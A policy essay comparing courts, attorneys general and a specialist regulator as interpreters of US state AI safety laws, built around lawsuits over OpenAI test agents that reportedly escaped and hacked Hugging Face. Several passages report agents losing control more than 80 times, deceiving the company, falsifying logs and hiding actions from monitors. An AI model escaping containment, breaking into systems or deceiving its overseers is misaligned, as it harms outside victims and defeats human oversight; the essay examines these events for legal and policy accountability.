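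However, van der Merwe and colleagues write that they would probably choose administrative regulation over courts if they had to pick one, and Ramakrishnan ends by calling regulation in advance "urgently required". Both argue for relying on courts until a regulator exists and keeping them as a supplement afterwards, an argument that fits California better than New York. Even where an agency exists, judges may make the final decision on what a statute means, as the US Supreme Court held for federal agencies in *Loper Bright* (2024).

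### How a court gives "reasonable care" its meaning

To win damages for negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. In California the judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury normally decides the rest. Suppose an escaped agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient is injured. The judge would decide whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to strangers such as this patient. The jury would decide whether the company should have cut its test machines off from the internet, and whether the patient would have been harmed anyway. Causation may be the hardest part to prove because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved.

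The duty is much narrower when nobody suffers physical injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company in a negligence suit. Hugging Face, which lost credentials and private data, might be unable to recover its losses for the same reason. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers would surely qualify. Until courts adopt this proposal, the claim that the duty already applies is weaker for hacking than for bodily harm.

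Courts also disagree about what a defendant should have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and report that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability for it would seem unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over misuse even when the manufacturers could foresee it. Van der Merwe and colleagues predict similar differences between states over AI, so a developer might owe damages in one state but not in another for the same conduct. Developers' own warnings may narrow the disagreement a little, since a company that has publicly predicted a kind of misuse will struggle to call it unforeseeable.

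A jury deciding whether the developer breached its duty can look at what other companies do. Industry custom is strong evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the matter. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an opinion by Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could fairly say it had followed custom. Hand held it liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". If most AI companies ran hacking tests without live monitoring of the agents, OpenAI could cite that practice in its defence, but it could still lose if such monitoring was available and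 cheap. Custom is also weak evidence in an industry with a handful of leading firms, most of them possible defendants.

Published standards are evidence of the same kind. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a statute designed to prevent the harm as powerful or even conclusive evidence. Compliance is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid a finding of negligence. An injured person could therefore try to cite a developer's breach of its own SB 53 framework as evidence of negligence, and a jury might then have to decide what a phrase such as "in conjunction with" meant in OpenAI's safety plan.

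Hand later put the underlying comparison into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Hand wrote that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on three things: the probability (P) that the barge would break away, the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. If the precaution would only have reduced the risk, P is the amount by which it would have lowered the probability.

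Suppose a developer could have sealed its test environment properly for $20 million, and an escape would do $1 billion of harm. The work would break even if it cut the chance of an escape by two percentage points. Reasonable care would therefore require it if it cut the chance from 4% to 1%, avoiding an expected $30 million of harm. If it cut the chance only from 2% to 1%, the expected saving would be $10 million, and the developer could reasonably decline to pay for it.

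The plaintiff's expert would testify to the first pair of figures and the developer's expert to the second. A harbour master can count how many barges break loose in a winter, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, and each model differs from the last. The arithmetic is easy, but the verdict depends on an estimate that specialists dispute. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses because she has the burden of proof. The formula helps least with the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are mainly about. Against a $10 billion harm, the same $20 million precaution is worth buying if it cuts the probability by just 0.2 percentage points, and it is hard to see how any expert could reliably tell a cut of 0.1 points from one of 0.3.

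Jurors rarely see the Hand formula. California's standard instructions ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and both of Hand's opinions came from admiralty cases, which judges decide without juries. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff's case go to the jury without further evidence of a breach when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. This would help plaintiffs who cannot show what went wrong inside a lab. It would do less to clarify the law, since a jury could find a developer negligent without identifying the precaution it should have taken.

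### What lawsuits bring out and what they settle

A lawsuit can produce evidence that no state office now receives. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. In a case over Hugging Face, discovery could bring out the agents' written reasoning and OpenAI's plans for the test. California Attorney General Rob Bonta maintains that he could not get enough evidence by investigation alone. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's suit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than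 80 times during testing.

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing what they find, even though society relies heavily on them to identify those risks. For this reason he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". His objection considerably weakens the argument from discovery, because a court can see only the records that a company chose to make.

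Courts also rule late. fathomai, the newsletter of an organization that favours private verification of AI developers, gives the example of a juror who must decide whether a company's choice of safety tests was reasonable ten years earlier. It argues that the field will have changed so much by then that companies will probably learn nothing from the verdict about what care requires of them. That is slightly overstated, because a ruling that a developer must watch its agents during dangerous tests would stay useful long after the model in the case had gone out of use. The newsletter also objects that judges and juries are not experts. The strength of that objection depends partly on how well they have handled technical evidence in other fields. For mass-casualty risks, delay is the more serious problem, because the first damages verdict would come only after a catastrophe had happened.

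Most disputes never produce a ruling. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that a case that does reach judgment can take years or even decades. They add that the threat of a long lawsuit can itself make a company more careful. That threat does not clarify what the law requires. Even a verdict may clarify little, because a jury normally gives no reasons, and in California only a published appellate opinion binds other courts.

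When appeal judges do turn "reasonable care" into a firm rule, they can get it wrong. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot see along a railway line must, if necessary, get out of his vehicle and look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the same court, limited the rule because getting out could be useless or even dangerous. The court corrected itself without new legislation, which is evidence that judge-made law is flexible, but seven years is a very long time in AI.

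Early rulings will most likely come from a group of cases about chatbots. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve of them, in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. McGuireWoods (2025) lists precautions that the plaintiffs call feasible and safer alternatives, including ending conversations about self-harm and better procedures for escalating a crisis. A jury could judge these more easily than the chance that a model escapes. Another complaint, *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), pleads negligence and wrongful death and demands a jury. In a similar case against the chatbot company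 Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida has already let a negligence claim proceed. Coordination should reduce inconsistent rulings within California, but not between states. It is uncertain how much developers could learn about containing agents that can hack from a decision about a suicidal user.

The defendant's size also limits what damages can achieve. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets is considering a $20 million precaution against a $50 billion catastrophe. If the precaution cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points, it avoids an expected $50 million of harm, so reasonable care requires it. But the company can never pay more than $5 billion, so the precaution saves it only $5 million in expected damages. On financial grounds alone, it would do better to take the risk, however accurately the court interpreted the standard. Insurance may not close the gap. Irreplaceable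 Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five leading developers, cites an admission in Anthropic's November share filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair. They recommend regulation for this part of the problem.

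### Judge or jury?

In California, either side in a suit for damages can normally insist on a jury. The attorney general can also sue for penalties, which are meant to punish or deter rather than compensate an injured person, and can do so without waiting for an injury. Whether a judge or a jury decides a penalty action depends on the statute. The main authority is a 2020 case about a company that charged borrowers to manage their loan payments. Four district attorneys accused it of misleading advertising and sought penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the company demanded a jury.

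In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020), California's Supreme Court refused to require a jury in cases under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye explained that California's constitution preserves the right to a jury in actions comparable to those that carried it in 1850, when the state adopted its first constitution. These were mainly "legal" claims, such as suits for damages, and the right does not extend to "equitable" claims, such as requests for an injunction. She placed the two laws in the equitable group, partly because terms as broad as "unfair" call for a judge's experience with similar business practices. An appeal court had reached the opposite result by following *Tull v. United States* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court required a jury in a federal penalty case. She replied that *Tull* interpreted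 a federal guarantee that does not apply in state courts.

She also limited the holding to those two laws, so it does not settle who would decide a penalty case under SB 53. A developer could argue that it is entitled to a jury because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The attorney general could answer that "material" and "foreseeable" are as open-ended as "unfair", and that the court in the 2020 ruling, according to the law firm Foley, regarded civil penalties as preventive rather than compensatory. The attorney general's argument seems somewhat better, but no court has had to decide between them. The choice would affect how much others could learn from the case, because after a trial without a jury, either party can ask the judge for a written explanation of the decision. Other developers could read that explanation, though it would not bind other courts.

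Bonta's suit against OpenAI does not yet raise the question. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta filed it in San Francisco on November 16. The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Under the 2020 ruling, a judge would try the unfair competition claim.

### LASST v. OpenAI

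Seven weeks earlier, on September 29, 2026, a private nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI in the same court over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST wants an injunction and no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling is publicly known.

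LASST sued OpenAI under the unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. It has not reported a negligence claim, so the case does not directly ask the court to define reasonable care. To show that a practice was unlawful, LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids a person to access a system "knowingly" and without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Either is harder to prove than carelessness. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still show what OpenAI's staff knew.

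The unfairness claim comes closer to negligence. LASST objects that OpenAI switched off safeguards against hacking, gave its agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and left others to bear the consequences. To decide whether that was unfair, a judge would have to weigh the value of the tests against the danger to outsiders, much as a jury would in a damages case. The judge would still be ruling on "unfair" business practices, and courts in negligence cases would not have to follow that ruling.

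The judge may never get that far, since LASST must first show that the intrusion injured LASST itself. It cites dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is not hopeless. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said his group acted because Hugging Face had not. Even a court with technical expertise can interpret the law only if someone with the right to sue chooses to, and a company that hosts AI models may have good commercial reasons not to sue a leading developer.

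An injunction could at least restrain OpenAI before another escape, which would address the complaint that courts act only after the harm. But one of the orders LASST wants would forbid OpenAI to access computers "knowingly" and without authorization, directly or through its agents. This largely repeats the existing statute and would not specify how the company should isolate a test or how closely it should watch it. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes an injunction would lead the industry to change how it develops models. To achieve that by interpretation, the judge would have to add technical detail that the request leaves out.

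The nonprofits that sued five developers in November, with Whitmer among their lawyers, want the court to go much further and freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they rely on the same unfair competition law and call developing superintelligence an unlawful practice. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. A judge can reasonably decide whether one company ran one test too carelessly, but most people would expect a legislature to decide whether an entire industry should stop, since a judge would find very little guidance on that in the word "unfair".

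## The case for attorneys general

An attorney general would not have to prove, as LASST must, that the Hugging Face intrusion injured the plaintiff, because the office sues for the state. It also would not have to wait for Hugging Face to decide whether suing a leading developer is good for business. In California, the office can demand documents and sworn testimony before it files a case and before anyone is hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025) cites the parts of the state constitution that make the attorney general California's chief law officer, require him to see that its laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", and have him elected at the same time as the governor.

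Attorneys general can also use laws that long predate frontier models. Bonta sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the intrusion. He relied on the unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably threatens the health or safety of a whole community. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In August the Office of Emergency Services had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the same intrusion under SB 53. The older laws let Bonta sue anyway, but they may also let the court decide the case without defining "critical safety incident".

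New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has gained a similar general power. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), the state's FAIR Business Act lets her sue over unfair or abusive conduct and makes her responsible for protecting businesses and nonprofits as well as consumers. She could try to use it if a developer's AI agents broke into a New York company's systems. Nobody else can bring such a claim, so a court will interpret "unfair" in that law only when she sues.

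### How the office gives a term meaning

| Tool | What a developer can learn from it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Which conduct the office thinks worth pursuing | Nobody |
| Investigative subpoena | Which events and records the office considers relevant | The recipient, who must answer or contest it |
| Complaint | The office's reading of the law, applied to one company | Nobody, unless a court accepts it |
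| Settlement | The precautions that one company has agreed to take | The parties |
| Published guidance | How the office expects to read a law | Nobody |
| Formal opinion | A reasoned answer to an official's legal question | Nobody, though courts may give it weight |
| Regulation | A definition or duty, settled after public comment | Everyone the statute covers |

Only regulations bind the whole industry, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to write them. The legislature removed a limited version of that power before passing the bill. The attorney general's office did write the first regulations under California's consumer privacy act, which took effect in 2020, but voters then moved that job to a new privacy agency.

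Subpoenas can change how companies use a term without settling its legal meaning. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced one to OpenAI at the end of September, in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but that number depends on what the company counted as one. Probably few of them, if any, caused the death or bodily injury that SB 53's definition requires. If other developers expect the office to ask about every escape, they may start logging escapes under OpenAI's wider meaning, even though no court has approved it.

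A complaint goes further because it has to connect a legal standard to facts. In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. SB 53 also uses "foreseeable" to define catastrophic risk. A ruling for Bonta would give developers some idea of what a court expects them to foresee, though it would not bind a court interpreting SB 53. Barmann reports that Bonta summarized the law at his press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". This is easy to remember, but "proper" is no more exact than "reasonable". The complaint is more useful where it identifies particular failures, such as ignoring or missing signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

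Settlements can be more exact still, since the parties can agree on a named precaution and a deadline, but they can also be vague. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation by the California Attorney General's Office over OpenAI's restructuring plans. The concessions the office won included a promise that "safety will be prioritized", which leaves most of the interpretation for later. Bonta's influence came largely from his duty to protect charitable assets, and OpenAI's concessions do not bind Anthropic or Google.

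Formal opinions may be the most neglected tool. California's attorney general writes them at the request of certain public officials, including individual legislators, so Bauer-Kahan could ask whether SB 53's exception for evaluations covers a hacking test. The office normally declines questions that are before a court, and it doesn't use opinions to resolve disputed facts. An opinion could therefore explain the exception in general but not decide whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company.

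The office could also publish guidance without waiting for a request. In January 2025 it issued advisories on how existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws apply to AI. However, California law bars state agencies from enforcing a general rule that has not gone through public notice and comment. Bonta could publish his view that a tenfold increase in risk is "material", but he could not enforce that threshold as a general rule without going through that process.

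### Staff and money

An attorney general's office needs people who can read an agent's logs before it can apply a phrase such as "deceptive techniques" to them. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 69, which would have required California's attorney general to set up an AI team, recruit or train technical staff and publish a yearly report on AI law. In a statement included in the committee's analysis, he warned that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies". The Senate passed the bill 35–0 and the analysis lists no opponents, but CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) records that a committee held the bill on August 29, 2025.

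Bonta went ahead without the bill. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He was building an AI accountability program by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office had already sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualized images made by its chatbot. Neither account gives the number of people he planned to hire. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under his name, which gives a rough idea of the legal team's size but not of its technical support.

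New York announced its AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the act, propose policy and lend technical expertise to other investigations in the attorney general's office. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, will run it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that hiring is under way. Neither outlet reports a headcount or budget. The unit must also help enforce laws on chatbot users who are suicidal, children's use of chatbots and intimate images, so frontier developers will get only part of its attention.

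Recruitment may be slow. StateScoop cites a November survey in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey covered officials who direct AI projects across state governments, not prosecutors, but both groups compete with AI companies for technical staff. Even a well-funded unit would have a small budget compared with the companies it opposes. Twenty people at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 or the RAISE Act allows the attorney general to penalize.

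### Whether the penalties justify a lawsuit

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a violation costs a developer at most $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Alston & Bird report that the earlier version of the RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation. $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and much less for a larger developer.

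If eight state lawyers spent a year litigating whether one unreported deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", they would cost $1.6 million at $200,000 each, before expert witness fees. If the term is so unclear that the state has an even chance of winning, the expected penalty is at most $500,000. The expected penalty would be higher if the company had missed several reports and a court treated each as a separate violation, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations.

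An attorney general doesn't have to make a profit, and a ruling on what "material" means could be worth far more to the public than the penalty. But the same lawyers could be doing other work. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts in some advertising cases have counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Counted that way, 400 customers would be enough to match SB 53's maximum penalty, and a chatbot company has millions. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI under state law.

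The low penalty caps also make settling cheap for a defendant, and if the case settles, no court interprets the term. A company might still fight to avoid a public finding that it broke a safety law. On balance, the penalties alone do not justify litigating an unclear term. An attorney general is more likely to add an SB 53 claim to a larger case the office already plans to bring, since the extra cost would be small.

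### Elections, secrecy and differences between states

Critics of elected prosecutors suspect them of choosing cases for publicity. The OpenAI lawsuit and the ASSET announcement do not look timed to win votes, since both came about two weeks after Californians and New Yorkers voted for attorney general on November 3, 2026, although Bonta had served his subpoena during the campaign. The kind of case that attorneys general bring is a better reason for concern. The Associated Press counts at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and other chatbot users. These claims are serious and easy for voters to understand. A candidate is unlikely to campaign on the meaning of "materially contribute", so an office that follows voters' concerns may leave the obscure terms alone.

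OpenAI makes a related complaint that Bonta's suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic may also face a case. An office with limited staff has to be somewhat selective. But a series of lawsuits develops the law from the facts of whichever company the office sues first, while a regulation would apply to all the companies from the same day.

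Secrecy makes the office less useful as an interpreter. Confidential investigations protect trade secrets and companies that did nothing wrong, but they also hide the office's reasoning. If Bonta's staff looked into the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and decided that OpenAI had read its own framework correctly, other developers could not learn from that decision. The office could publish short explanations of closed cases with confidential details removed, as the Federal Trade Commission sometimes does. SB 69's yearly report might have been a natural place for them.

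States have chosen different legal theories. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in Florida's complaint, including negligence and product liability, and describes the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product as the most consequential. Bonta treats OpenAI's testing practices as a public nuisance. If both theories succeed, a developer might have to meet two sets of duties that nobody designed to fit together. This danger is greater for the term "catastrophic risk", because three states have adopted nearly the same definition and each attorney general can argue for a different reading.

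Attorneys general often handle this problem by forming a coalition of several states that share an investigation and negotiate one settlement. They can also cooperate on AI. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a letter from 36 of them opposing a federal measure to override state AI laws. But agreeing to keep their own powers is much easier than agreeing on what a term means. A joint settlement by California, New York and Illinois would carry more weight, because few frontier developers could ignore all three.

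Coalitions can also share the cost of experts. Experts working for the state under a subpoena could be valuable because they would not need a company's agreement on the scope of their inquiry, though the company could still fight the subpoena in court. By contrast, Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident to an 18-day period, and that the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. But experts hired for one case leave when it ends, and may take much of what the office has learned with them.

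Some offices pay private law firms a share of the money they recover. This gives a small office more lawyers, but it also gives the firm a reason to favor the interpretation that produces the largest award. In 2010, California's Supreme Court allowed such arrangements in public nuisance cases on condition that government lawyers keep control. Bonta's complaint lists only state lawyers. SB 53's $1 million penalty would attract few private firms, so outside counsel would probably strengthen the big consumer cases but do little to help enforce SB 53.

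### When the prosecutor defines the offence

An attorney general's office that wants to win a case has a reason to read the law broadly, and may do so after the defendant has acted. The same office must defend the state's laws when companies attack them as too vague. xAI has asked a court to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes California Attorney General Rob Bonta's reply that the statute provides "sufficient guidance". He may well be right about that law, but an attorney general who regularly has to argue that AI statutes are clear will find it hard to admit publicly that one of them needs explaining.

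The usual reply is that a judge makes the final decision and the attorney general only argues for a reading. That protects a company willing to go to trial more than one that settles because a long public fight would do it more harm than accepting a reading it thinks is wrong. Many regulators also write rules and then enforce them, so the conflict is not unique to attorneys general. But unlike an attorney general, a regulator has to publish a draft rule and consider objections before the rule takes effect.

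New York removes much of the awkwardness by separating rulemaking from enforcement, but only if the two offices agree. If the rulemaking office read "critical safety incident" narrowly, ASSET could still sue a developer that had relied on that reading.

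## The case for a specialist regulator

A regulator with rulemaking power can tell every developer what a term requires before any of them has broken the law. Attorneys general and courts mostly have to explain a term by applying it to a company that has already acted. Supporters of a specialist AI regulator also expect it to employ staff who can read a model evaluation, see confidential results from all the leading developers, and revise a definition without waiting for a new statute.

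The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI used proxy tests and its own experts to judge the model's autonomy, shows why expert staff matter. Checking that judgement requires knowing what the proxies measure, how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out, and whether success on a network without defenders means much. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) quotes Ben Snyder of Encode, who wants independent experts with the same background as company researchers so that companies cannot "run circles around them". Snyder was arguing for state-licensed examiners, but the point applies equally to an agency's staff. A court can hear experts during a trial but doesn't keep them on for the next case.

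An agency could also compare developers. Suppose five companies test whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor. Four add safeguards if the model succeeds in one of a hundred attempts, and the fifth waits until it succeeds in ten. A court hearing a case against the fifth company would learn this only if the plaintiff obtained the others' results. A regulator that received all five sets of results could see the difference and write one rule for everybody. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of some risk assessments, but it cannot make rules based on them.

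In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in asking the Senate to let government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. Their main reason was distrust of companies that write their own rules. This supports public standards in general but not necessarily an agency, since Congress could write the standards itself. The case for an agency depends more on how often the standards will need to change.

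### Updating definitions without a new statute

The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that passing a statute takes more effort than making a rule and gives opponents more chances to stop it, and that agencies can build deeper knowledge of a narrow field than legislators can. It adds that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to attack in court. The paper therefore sees advantages in having the legislature write a broad definition and an agency add a detailed one and keep it current. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked this way. It described dangerous models in general terms, told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations until the department did so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

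SB 1047 shows why it matters which parts of a definition an agency may change. An early version also covered future models that matched the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the law would have kept up as training became more efficient. The final version replaced this test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. An agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the dollar figure. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. Four years later, a developer could use almost four times as much computing power before the law applied. Lowering the computing threshold would not help, because a model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered.

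American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in a similar way. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, so updating the limit quickly was of little use, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

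Agencies can also be slow. A federal rule can take several months to several years to go from proposal to final text, and White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023, when it waived a 30-day waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China. A legislature can also set a deadline for the agency.

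The legislature has to give the agency about the right amount of power to define terms. An agency that may adjust only a computing threshold cannot switch to a better measure. If it may define "frontier model" however it likes, unelected officials decide whom the law covers, and a court may find that the legislature gave away too much power. Leaving the power unstated is also risky. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Congress had told it to set standards for such motors but had not expressly told it to define them. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. *Legal Considerations* argues that such a rule would be easier to challenge since *Loper Bright*, and that federal agencies may regulate more timidly as a result. It advises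 legislators to name the term they want the agency to define.

The paper is about which models a law should cover. Its argument extends fairly well to "deceptive techniques" and "loss of control", which describe the behaviour of models, but is much weaker for "material". An engineer may be better than a judge at estimating how much a model raises the chance of an attack, but whether the public should accept that increase is not an engineering question. According to the paper, risk is also harder to measure than capabilities, and capabilities are harder to measure than computing power. An agency would therefore have the most difficulty updating the definitions that caused the disputes of 2026, and the least with those that SB 53 already fixes with numbers.

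### New York's DIGIT office

New York has gone furthest towards an agency. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives rulemaking power to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Section 1429, which grants this power, has only two sentences. The first authorizes rules to implement the act "as needed". The second lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", such as for information after a critical safety incident and copies of developers' frameworks.

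The first sentence would probably support a rule that explains an existing term. For example, DIGIT could make a developer's last risk summary the baseline for "materially increased" risk and list falsified activity logs as a deceptive technique. That would have answered two of the hardest questions about the Hugging Face intrusion. But DIGIT could not drop the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury, because the statute states it explicitly.

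The second sentence may let DIGIT avoid this limit by requiring reports of escapes that hurt nobody, without calling them critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to transmit a document required "under this article", which probably includes a document that a rule requires. A developer might argue that a power to "consider" requirements does not include a power to impose them. That reading is hard to accept, because the office could consider requirements without a statute allowing it to.

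Neither sentence seems to let DIGIT prescribe safeguards. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul suggested the state could investigate an AI "kill switch". But the RAISE Act does not require any particular precaution, so a rule requiring a kill switch would not implement any provision of the act.

DIGIT also controls registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT might try to use this clause to ask about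 safety, but that would stretch a provision meant mainly to identify developers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on November 10. A company that failed to file for a year would owe DIGIT $365,000 in daily penalties, plus any unpaid share of costs and anything the attorney general won in court.

The developers pay all the office's direct and indirect costs "in pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If DIGIT cost $5 million a year and ten companies paid equally, each would owe $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A lack of funding is therefore unlikely to stop New York from hiring engineers, although state pay scales might.

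DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, whose ASSET Unit brings the cases, but it doesn't have to pass them on. If it decides that an incident does not qualify and keeps the report, it is interpreting the statute, and few people will see that interpretation because the reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. From 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

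As of December 5, 2026, no proposed DIGIT rule on the act's terms is publicly known. New York normally allows at least 60 days for public comment, so the act will take effect on January 1 without such a rule unless the office uses an emergency procedure. Developers would then have to make their first 72-hour decisions from the statute alone, much as they do in California.

### Who would decide under the new bills

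The federal government has an expert body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it cannot give orders. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models by agreement with developers and publishes guidance. It can advise a company that a test was too weak, but no statute lets it demand a model, impose a safeguard or penalize a company that ignores its advice. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House draft from June 2026 that would write CAISI into law and have it certify private auditors.

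CAISI's advice can still become binding through state law. A developer that promises in its published framework to follow a CAISI guideline has to keep that promise. New York, like California, may also let developers follow federal guidance on incident reporting instead of its own requirements. A developer that chose the federal guidance and failed to meet it would violate New York law, even if the guidance was voluntary at the federal level.

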